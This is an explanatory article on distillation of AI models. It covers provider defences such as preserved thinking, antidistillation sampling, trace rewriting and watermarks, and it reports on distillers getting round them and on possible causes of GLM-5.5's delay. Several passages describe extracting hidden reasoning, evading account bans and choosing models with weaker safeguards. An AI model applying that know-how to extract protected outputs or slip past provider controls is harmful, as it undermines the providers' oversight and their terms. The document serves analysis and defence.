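Many developers edit conversations for good reasons. When a conversation gets long, their software may replace the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. It may also insert a reminder and later remove it, or give Claude different tools for a new stage of the work. All of these changes can cause errors under preserved thinking, as can an image link in an earlier message if the file behind it changes.

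A developer can tell the API to discard the affected blocks and continue. Claude then has to work without its earlier reasoning, so it can produce many more tokens, which raises the bill. Anthropic recommends discarding blocks only as a temporary fix. It has added its own features for compaction and for changing instructions or tools in mid-conversation, some of which are still in testing. When software switches a conversation from Fable 5.1 to an earlier Claude model, that model also has to work without Fable's reasoning, and the API doesn't tell the developer unless they have asked for notices.

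In return, replies are faster and cheaper when a conversation only grows and its beginning never changes, because Anthropic can reuse work from previous requests. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own app or its programming tool, Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

OpenAI has a similar measure. Its API ties the protected reasoning to the messages before it. If someone edits an earlier message, Anthropic's API returns an error by default, while OpenAI's drops the reasoning that followed and continues. OpenAI's approach is less disruptive for developers, but they may not realise why the answers have got worse.

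In internal tests published by OpenAI, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei reports. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, extracting 100,000 reasoning traces would take about 185,000 attempts at the old rate and 50 million at the new one. The larger campaign would also be much easier to detect.

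Distillation could be harder or easier than this test suggests. The test can only include attacks that OpenAI's staff thought to try, and a distiller needs just one they missed. The two figures also cover only two models and don't show how well OpenAI's other models resist such attacks. Still, this is the only numerical evidence from either company that a measure against distillation works, and the reduction is very large.

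### Answers that are harder to learn from

A provider could go further and change the model's outputs so that a student learns less from them. The idea goes back to antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed at Carnegie Mellon University. When the teacher picks each token, the method adds a bonus for tokens that would harm a student:

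$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ln p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $p_T(x)$ is the probability that the teacher assigns to token $x$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\Delta(x)$ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and when it is zero the teacher generates text normally.

The provider does not know what student the distiller is training, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It would take far too long to train the stand-in on every possible token and test the result. Instead, the researchers make a copy of the stand-in and shift its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen skill, such as mathematics. They then compare the probabilities from the two versions:

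$$\Delta(x) \approx \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{stand-in}}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. A token that the worse version favours gets a higher score, because a student that learns to write it will tend to move in the same bad direction. The provider prepares the worse version once. After that it only has to run the two small models alongside the teacher.

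Making the text worse for training can also make it worse for users. In the earlier example, "Take the tablets with", the teacher's probabilities were 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for "water" and 0.1 for "milk". Suppose only "milk" would harm the student. If $\lambda\Delta$ for "milk" is 1, its probability at temperature 1 rises to 0.23. If it is 2, the probability rises to 0.45 and "milk" becomes the most likely word, which is worse advice.

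Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student was a Llama model from Meta and the stand-in was a Qwen model, so the defence did not depend on guessing the student's design. They compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random. Raising the temperature enough to push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still get 70% of the problems right for the same effect on the student.

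That is much better than random noise, but still a serious drawback for a commercial product. A later analysis, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), found that the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. Customers who pay for the best available model are unlikely to accept a 20% drop in its accuracy.

A provider could limit the damage by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. eSecurity Planet reports that the three American security agencies that issued the September advisory recommend such targeted changes. But if half of the provider's flags are wrong, half of the altered answers go to honest customers. These customers may act on a subtly worse answer without knowing it is worse, whereas they would at least notice a refusal.

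Distillers may also notice the countermeasures. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes Chinese developers checking the quality of the outputs they collect to detect countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that earlier methods, including antidistillation sampling, produce text so odd that a small language model can pick it out. The paper presents a version that concentrates on the few sentences that matter most to the reasoning. This version still made student models worse, and the text stayed coherent.

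Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the teacher model has finished, so the teacher's own reasoning is unaffected. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a second model is instructed to rewrite each trace so that it stays useful to a reader but becomes less useful for training a student model. The 2025 work on reformulated traces has the same aim and uses a small extra model to change both the wording and the structure with little compute. If such methods prove reliable, providers could show users much more of the reasoning than a summary does.

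However, defences of this type easily break once the student goes through reinforcement learning, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That is a serious weakness against developers such as Z.ai, which use a great deal of reinforcement learning anyway. Even if altered traces do not stop a distiller, they could still increase the computing power it needs, because the student would have to recover from the damage.

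In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. Its September report describes summaries and preserved thinking but no deliberate spoiling of answers. Fable 5.1 puts a statistical watermark in its text, a pattern of word choices that Anthropic can detect but readers cannot. Anthropic presents the watermark as a way to show where text came from. The work on trace rewriting also uses watermarks, to protect the teacher's owner. A watermark does not stop anyone from training on the text, and because Anthropic's contains no information about the customer, it could not identify the account that collected the text.

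### How distillers have responded

Account bans have caused disruption but have not kept determined users out. Alibaba, for example, switched to its second pool of accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic first dated Alibaba's campaign from 22 April to 5 June, but the total Anthropic published in September covers May to July. If both refer to the same operation, Alibaba kept collecting for weeks after Anthropic identified it.

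The same thing happened with a platform that gave biology researchers in unsupported regions hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator returned within days. Resellers plan for such losses. CNAS found that one of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe distillers' systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

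Bans can still slow a distiller, since new accounts cost money and an interruption may delay a training run that depends on Claude's grades. Nobody outside these companies knows how large that effect is. Losing a day's work to a ban every few months would hardly matter, but bans every few days might make Claude too unreliable to use in training.

Z.ai is the clearest case of a developer giving up on distilling a model. It tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, but Anthropic says that its safeguards spoiled the results and that Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

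However, Fable's cyber safeguards stopped them. These safeguards exist to prevent people from using the model for attacks, not to prevent distillation, and they would not have stopped Z.ai from collecting data on mathematics or ordinary programming. Fable may also refuse requests from honest security researchers, who then have to use a less capable model. Z.ai continued distilling from models that were easier to exploit, so strong protection on one model is less useful while similar models remain easier to exploit.

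Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. Restricting access appears to be the most effective measure, but it prevents everyone else from using the models.

Anthropic's published totals for the Chinese campaigns end in July, before it started to enforce preserved thinking on 31 August, so they can't show the effect of enforcement. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, also before enforcement began, so preserved thinking could only have held back later GLM models.

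## The November 2026 reports that GLM-5.5 was late

Z.ai designed GLM-5.5, one of those later models, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.3. On 26 November, three days after Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was behind schedule. The Business Times carried the story, and Constantin (2026) summarised the part about Moonshot in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

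Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the number of sources varies by claim. Two of the forecasts concern computing power abroad. Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department's overseas computing rule has required licences when data centres outside the United States give Chinese firms large amounts of capacity on advanced US chips.

| Claim | Who told Reuters | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not yet done so | Two people | Event |
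| Better safeguards against distillation had partly held it up | One of the two | Explanation |
| Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by year-end | The same person | Plan |
| The overseas computing rule could push the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later | The same person | Forecast |
| Safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work | One person familiar with Moonshot | Explanation |
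| Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models | The same person | Event |
| The time between Moonshot's major releases could double, putting Kimi K4 around mid-2027 | "People familiar with the matter" | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |

Reuters concluded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts had slowed Chinese AI development. Its direct evidence was one person's account of Z.ai and one person's account of Moonshot. Neither includes a measurement, such as how many exchanges the company lost or how much worse its models performed without them.

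### What "partly" leaves open

The best-supported claim about GLM-5.5 is that it missed its schedule. Two people gave the same planned release month, and anyone could see that the model was not out.

The cause of the delay is harder to establish. A developer can know that its accounts keep getting banned, or that it has collected fewer reasoning traces than it wanted, but not know how much sooner it would otherwise have finished. Reuters did not say what job its source had or how the source knew about the safeguards. An engineer who prepared GLM-5.5's training data would be a much better source than an investor who had heard an explanation for the delay.

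The source said that the safeguards were part of the cause, but did not say how much of the delay they caused or what the other causes were. The computing rule is not necessarily one of them, because the source mentioned it as a reason for a further delay and it had been in force for only a week.

The source also did not say which safeguards were responsible. The Reuters story is about OpenAI and Anthropic, but the sentence about GLM-5.5 mentions neither company. Z.ai could have lost accounts, received summaries instead of full reasoning, or been hindered by Anthropic's new checks on edited conversations.

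The source said Z.ai had hoped to complete training by year-end, which implies that training was still under way in late November but doesn't show which stage it had reached. Answers from American models are most useful in post-training, so a shortage of them would be a weaker explanation for the delay if Z.ai was still pre-training GLM-5.5.

### How late GLM-5.5 was

Reuters published its story with four days left in November, but Constantin already described that month's target as missed. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) still treated the launch as a future event.

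It is less clear how the November plan fits with the hope of a release by year-end. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, an article for a German AI site, Cornelißen (2026) treats year-end as Z.ai's new target after the company gave up on November. That is the most natural reading, although Reuters did not say when Z.ai set either date.

On that reading, the source described two separate delays:

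- The first is from November to the end of December, or between one and two months. The safeguards were part of the reason for it.
- The second is from the end of December into the first quarter of 2027 or later. It had not happened, and the source linked it to the computing rule.

If GLM-5.5 comes out in March 2027, it will be about four months late, but the source's account would support blaming the safeguards for only part of the first month or two. A lack of outputs from American models could keep slowing Z.ai after December, but the source did not predict this, at least in what Reuters published.

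### Moonshot's new teachers

The person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work. Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes. *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs* (Abdullahi, 2026) likewise cites one person who knew about Moonshot's operations as its source for the switch.

A developer that switches to a new teacher model has to find a way to access it, test which prompts work and check whether its answers are good enough. This takes some time even if the new model is as capable as the old one. But the developer can keep distilling, so the effect of OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures depends on what other companies allow.

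Google and Meta may present different obstacles. Gemini is a closed model, so Moonshot would have to send its requests through Google's service or a reseller, where Google can look for suspicious accounts. But Meta's Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, so developers can run it on their own machines without an account that Meta could ban. Neither Constantin nor Abdullahi names the Meta models that Moonshot was using, so it is unclear whether Moonshot broke Meta's terms or needed Meta's cooperation.

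Reuters' source did not connect the safeguards to a missed release at Moonshot. The company had released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and its next major model, Kimi K4, was not yet due in November. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, which would put K4 in about mid-January 2027.

The later date for K4 comes from doubling that interval to twelve months, which moves the release from mid-July 2026 to mid-July 2027 and matches the forecast of "around mid-2027". The forecast depends on Moonshot losing all the overseas computing power it rents to train its models, and has nothing to do with distillation. To avoid this, Moonshot had stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin.

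### How other outlets retold the story

Reuters used the headline that chip curbs and a distillation crackdown "threaten" Chinese model development. The word "threaten" covers both a delay that had already begun and one that might follow. The story separates the two, but many readers see only the headline, and several later articles blurred the distinction further.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) dropped the word "partly" and reported that the safeguards had "already held up development" of GLM-5.5, which makes them sound like the whole explanation. Its opening also presented the computing rule as already a cause of the delay. The text below the headline added DeepSeek to the companies whose flagship models were stalling, but the only evidence it gave about DeepSeek was an estimate of how far Chinese models might fall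 behind in future.

Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, an article for the Pakistani site Paktechstan, made the opposite change. In the headline, Faisal blames only chips and says that GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 "slip into 2027", as if both delays had happened. This is doubly misleading for Kimi K4, because Moonshot's normal schedule would have put it in 2027 anyway. In the text, Faisal says that the new restrictions "could" push GLM-5.5 into 2027, but omits the condition about overseas computing from the sentence saying that Moonshot expects its development cycles to double.

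EconoTimes kept the word "could" in its headline, but it too named only the limits on computing power. The headline did not mention that Reuters' source had given distillation safeguards as a reason for the existing delay.

In France, Le Fil IA's *Après le blocage d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic, un développeur chinois d'IA se tourne* (2026) reported that both Z.ai and Moonshot had to postpone their next flagship models, and that GLM-5.5 was expected to slip into the first quarter of 2027. Reuters had reported only a possible delay for GLM-5.5 and a conditional one for Moonshot's Kimi K4. AI agents wrote the summary from an article in The Decoder, and the site published it without a human reading it first.

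Even Constantin, who kept the word "partly" and separated the forecast from the existing delay, wrote under a subheading that says new computing rules and tougher safeguards are both slowing Chinese developers now.

Because of these differences, a reader told that chip curbs stalled GLM-5.5 would credit the Commerce Department, while one told that anti-distillation blocks held it up would credit OpenAI and Anthropic. The articles add no evidence for the delay. They repeat what the same two people told Reuters, and the explanation still comes from one of them.

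### The Information's reporting

The Information, an American technology news outlet, has investigated distillation using its own anonymous sources. It published *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* on 28 October, a month before the Reuters story, so the article cannot have been a retelling. According to the article, DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September.

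The next day the Thai news site RYT9 published a summary naming Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgraded DeepSeek model released on 17 October, as the models that benefited. It also said that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs and that neither they nor OpenAI had commented.

This report complicates the explanation for GLM-5.5's delay. If DeepSeek and Moonshot could train on Astra's outputs in September and October, OpenAI's safeguards did not stop two of Z.ai's main rivals while Z.ai was preparing for a November release. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra's hidden reasoning was easy to extract.

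Several explanations could reconcile the two reports. Z.ai may have had less success than its rivals in getting access to Astra. It may have depended more on Claude, which Anthropic had begun to protect with stricter checks at the end of August. OpenAI may also have strengthened its defences later in the autumn, too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro but in time to disrupt the final work on GLM-5.5. No published evidence shows which of these happened.

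Cornelißen describes further reporting by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up their efforts since September. The companies were reportedly giving worse answers to suspicious requests or passing those requests to weaker models, and Chinese researchers suspected that the answers contained watermarks. Anthropic's September report does not mention deliberately worse answers, so this would add significantly to what is publicly known about the measures.

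Sending worse answers would also help explain how safeguards could cause a delay. A distiller knows at once when a request has been refused and can try something else, but it may add a worse answer to the training data and discover the problem only when the student model does badly in tests. It would then have to find and remove the bad examples and repeat some of the training. Whether this happened to Z.ai is unknown.

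The same reporting included an October estimate by DeepSeek researchers that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if distillation became completely impossible. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article for Tom's Hardware, puts the nine months in a headline that also lists export controls and "maturing chip stacks", but the DeepSeek estimate, as Cornelißen reports it, concerned only the loss of distillation.

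It is uncertain whether The Information independently confirmed the delay to GLM-5.5. Cornelißen took the dates from the German news site heise, which cited Reuters and The Information together. The two outlets have different reporters, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

### Google as the next target

The claim that Chinese developers were turning to Google has better support. On 3 December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited people with direct knowledge who said Chinese developers were rushing to distil the latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder.

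Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, adds that Google DeepMind had detected a sharp rise in unusual demand for its Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon models. The pattern of requests closely matched distillation by Chinese companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), two people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions said it was banning suspicious accounts and preparing more measures.

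Those two people were in a position to know what Google was seeing, whereas Reuters' source knew about Moonshot. Because the reports rely on sources with different knowledge, the change they both describe is more likely to have been real. However, Faisal notes that The Information named no Chinese company, so its report does not confirm that Moonshot had switched to Gemini. The claim that Moonshot was also distilling Meta's models still depends on Reuters' one source.

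The companies have said little. Z.ai, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Abdullahi, writing on 30 November, mentioned no later reply from Moonshot, Google or Meta. Google had not commented publicly on The Information's report when Faisal wrote about it on 3 December. Failing to answer a reporter within a few hours neither confirms nor denies the story, and Z.ai and Moonshot would have little to gain from discussing a late product or their use of a competitor's model.

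## Computing power and other possible causes of the delay

If the safeguards were only part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late, a shortage of chips is the obvious other candidate. Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best American chips, and in the month the model was due, a new American rule made them harder to rent abroad. The model's size may also have contributed, because GLM-5.5 was about four times as large as GLM-5.3, and developers often finish large models late even without interference from abroad.

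### What the overseas computing rule requires

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Developers took advantage of this gap. Cornelißen cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

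In mid-November, BIS released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip suppliers and data centres, not their Chinese customers, to get licences. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts providing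 that much power to Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

BIS measures computing power in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The licence requirement begins above 12 million:

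$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* rounds this limit to 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Indirect access counts towards the limit, for example when a cloud reseller trains a model for a Chinese firm. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also covers "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, but TechPowerUp says the exemption excludes anything that generates text or code.

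Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, so it may approve some.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The limit on serving Chinese firms still applies everywhere, so an exempt American cloud company in Malaysia cannot rent unlimited capacity to Z.ai.

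### The test of timing

The rule was in force for only the last 12 days of the month in which Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5. A week after it took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had hoped to finish training by the end of the year. If the model still needed weeks of training then, it was almost certainly late before the rule began.

Data centres that already rented chips to Z.ai also had until February to get a licence. But Morrison Foerster says BIS made contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese companies, which could have persuaded a cautious provider to drop those customers at once. Even then, Z.ai would have lost less than two weeks of computing before its planned month ended.

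It is easier to see how the rule could lengthen the delay. New shipments have needed a licence since 19 November, so Z.ai can no longer count on renting extra capacity from newly equipped data centres to make up lost time. From 17 February it could also lose capacity it already rents. Reuters' source forecast a launch in 2027, which is consistent with this, but a February deadline would not prevent a December launch. The forecast makes more sense if Z.ai needed more chips to finish training, expected its providers to withdraw early, or needed rented chips to run the finished model for customers.

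### Whether chips became scarcer before November

The older export controls can explain why Chinese developers are generally slower than they would otherwise be. They explain a missed date less well, because Z.ai made its November plan while they were in force. They could have caused the delay only if Z.ai overestimated what it could do with its chips or ended up with fewer than it expected.

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports during 2026. In January, BIS began considering licences for certain advanced chips case by case. Applicants had to list any remote users in China or with Chinese parent companies, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). By June, the Commerce Department had announced that it would enforce licence requirements on chips sent to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt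 Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The announcement could have forced a Chinese company planning to equip its own data centre abroad that summer to change its plans, but there is no public evidence that Z.ai had such plans.

Companies may also have acted before the November rule was released. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process. The word "long-awaited" in its title suggests that the industry had expected a rule for some time, and data centres may have turned down new Chinese customers because of it. But a Chinese developer that expected a rule had good reason to rent as many chips as it could and train quickly while it still had access. Expecting the rule could therefore have either delayed GLM-5.5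 or sped it up.

Reuters' source also did not mention a loss of computing power as a reason for the delay that had already happened. If a provider had cut Z.ai off in October, the source would probably have said so.

### How much computing a model of this size needs

A rough calculation shows why the limit of 750 H100s matters. In a large model such as GLM-5, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

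$$C \approx 6ND$$

Suppose that GLM-5.5 has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. These figures are illustrative, because Z.ai has not released the model. The total would be

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}$$

Chips run below their peak speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If each H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, then 750 of them would need

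$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{25}}{750 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 690 \text{ days}$$

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. At the same proportion, a 3-trillion-parameter model would use about 160 billion.

| Active parameters | Tokens | Days on 750 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
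|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 20 trillion | 230 | 1,900 |
| 100 billion | 30 trillion | 690 | 5,800 |
| 160 billion | 30 trillion | 1,100 | 9,300 |

In every case, a data centre that stayed below the limit would take far too long to pre-train the model. Z.ai could not easily solve this by renting 750 H100s at each of eight sites. During pre-training the chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model, so the sites would need fast connections, and BIS would then probably treat them as linked.

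Fine-tuning takes much less computing. If Z.ai's alleged exchanges with Claude came to 17 billion tokens, 750 H100s could train the example model on all of them once in under ten hours. Reinforcement learning can take much longer.

The rule therefore mainly affects pre-training, which a developer cannot finish without enough chips. The safeguards mainly affect later training, because a developer without the outputs of American models can finish pre-training on schedule but may then struggle to improve the model.

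### Z.ai's own chips

Constantin notes that Z.ai depends less on foreign data centres than Moonshot does, because Z.ai has begun to run a large data centre of its own in China.

Bloomberg reported in July that Z.ai had finished building the 1-gigawatt data centre, which contains only Chinese chips. Z.ai had switched on part of it and intended to use it to develop GLM models, according to a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story, 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said Z.ai had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. James (2026) wrote in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the site is among the largest of any Chinese model developer.

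These details come from anonymous sources, and the later articles mostly repeat Bloomberg's reporting. Z.ai also benefited from the news. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reported that its shares rose 37 per cent. One gigawatt is the capacity of the whole site, and it is unclear how much of that Z.ai was using in July or had added by November.

If the report is accurate, Z.ai could train a very large model without renting any American chips. If each chip sustained half the H100's speed, a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips would complete the example pre-training run in 104 days. Had Z.ai started on 21 July, when the news appeared, it would have finished on 2 November. At a quarter of the H100's speed, the run would have lasted until mid-February.

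A much smaller shortfall would also have delayed the launch. If Z.ai had planned for the 104-day run and its chips turned out 20 per cent slower than expected, training would have taken 130 days, pushing a mid-November launch into December. That could explain much of the reported delay even if Z.ai had lost no access to American models' outputs or overseas computing.

Training on Chinese chips is also risky because developers have less experience with them and have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its R2 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed a launch planned for May. Z.ai may have avoided such problems by training GLM-5.5 on Nvidia chips, but then we could infer little about the delay from the data centre.

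There is less direct evidence of a chip shortage at Z.ai than at its competitors. According to 凤凰网科技, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 in July, to keep enough computing power for existing ones. The article also says that China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan (295 billion dollars) on data centres over five years to relieve a national shortage. It doesn't report a similar suspension at Z.ai, but Z.ai probably wouldn't need to build such a large data centre if it had ample computing power.

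Developers need chips to answer customers' requests as well as to train models, and Moonshot's experience suggests that a shortage of chips for serving customers could also delay a release. A model with four times as many parameters needs more chips, so Z.ai could finish GLM-5.5 and still wait until it had enough to offer it.

### The risk of a much larger model

Z.ai could make its updates to GLM-5 mainly through further training, but a model with 3 trillion parameters needs a new pre-training run. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and took about six and a half months to produce GLM-5, which was twice as large. It planned to quadruple that size for GLM-5.5 in about nine and a half months, while also releasing several updates to GLM-5.

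Even storing a larger model during training is harder. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, including the recent corrections to it. That comes to about 12 terabytes for GLM-5.3 and 48 terabytes for a model with 3 trillion parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Z.ai would need 600 of them, or the equivalent in Chinese chips, just to hold the larger model. It would also have to divide the model among more chips and coordinate them.

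When a developer trains a model on thousands of chips, something often breaks. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After a failure, the developer normally restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If the training itself becomes unstable and the model stops improving, engineers may have to return to a copy saved several days earlier and change the training method.

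The Chinese developer Moonshot overcame these problems with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot changed the network's design to keep training stable at that size. Z.ai had no published experience with a model nearly as large, and a plan based on its smaller models could easily have been too optimistic.

Z.ai's releases had also become less frequent. GLM-5.4 appeared 14 weeks after GLM-5.3, while the three previous updates had come 8 to 10 weeks apart. Constantin calls GLM-5.4 a stopgap. The longer interval began before the computing rule, which is further evidence that the rule was not the original cause. Work on a difficult new model could explain the slowdown, but so could a loss of Claude's outputs starting in September.

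### Releases that slip for other reasons

Z.ai had delayed a release for a safety review only three months earlier. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but kept the parameters private for two weeks, and Cornelißen dates their publication to the end of the month. The model had become much better at hacking, which was a good reason to check it before letting anyone download it.

A similar review could delay GLM-5.5 by weeks, especially if the model is even better at hacking than GLM-5.3. But the review of GLM-5.3 delayed only the download, and Z.ai launched the model before the review was complete. A safety review also probably did not cause the November delay if Z.ai was still training GLM-5.5 late that month.

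Other developers have missed their dates too:

- OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in June 2025. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and published the model on 5 August.
- Elon Musk said that xAI would release Grok 3 by the end of 2024. The company launched it in February 2025.
- Meta intended to release Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that Meta had postponed it to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

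None of these companies blamed a crackdown on distillation. OpenAI and xAI were each one to two months late, about as late as GLM-5.5 would be if Z.ai released it in December. Behemoth is perhaps the closest comparison because of its size, and Meta could buy American chips freely.

These examples show that a delay of a month or two needs no unusual explanation. They do not show how often developers miss their dates, because companies rarely publish their internal schedules and journalists have more reason to report a delay than a model that arrived on time.

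### Comparing the causes

A person who knew about the delay named the safeguards as a cause, while most of the other explanations have no such source. The size of the model and problems with Chinese chips would fit the dates just as well, but no source has publicly blamed either for this delay. The rule fits only the later part of the delay.

The causes could also make one another worse. With fewer reasoning traces from Claude, Z.ai would need more computing power for reinforcement learning. It might have made up for the lost traces in days with plenty of spare chips, but could have needed weeks with few. In that case, it would make little sense to attribute some of those weeks to the safeguards and the rest to the chip shortage.

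| Possible cause | Part of the delay it could explain | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against distillation | Some of the slip from November to year-end | One source named them, and Anthropic began stricter checks on 31 August | Z.ai was still pre-training in November, or had already collected the outputs it needed |
| Overseas computing rule | A further delay into 2027 | The same source's forecast, and the 17 February licence deadline | Z.ai releases the model by year-end, or needs no rented American chips |
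| Earlier shortage of chips | The November slip, if Z.ai had fewer chips than planned | Export controls, and shortages elsewhere in China | Z.ai had all the computing power it had planned for |
| Problems with Chinese chips | The November slip and possibly more | Z.ai's new data centre, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 | Z.ai trained GLM-5.5 on Nvidia chips, or its own chips performed as planned |
| Size of the model | The November slip and possibly more | A fourfold increase in parameters, and Meta's trouble with Behemoth | Pre-training finished on schedule |
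| Safety review | Days or weeks after training ends | The two-week hold on GLM-5.3's parameters | Z.ai releases the model as soon as training ends |

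## What the delays show about Chinese reliance on American models

Even if the safeguards did hold up GLM-5.5, the delay alone does not show how badly Z.ai needed American models. A developer can rely on another company's outputs in three ways:

- **For speed:** it could build the same model without them, but later.
- **For low cost:** it could build the same model without them, but would have to spend more on computing power, human experts and failed experiments.
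- **For level:** it could not build a model that good without them, however long it worked or however much it spent.

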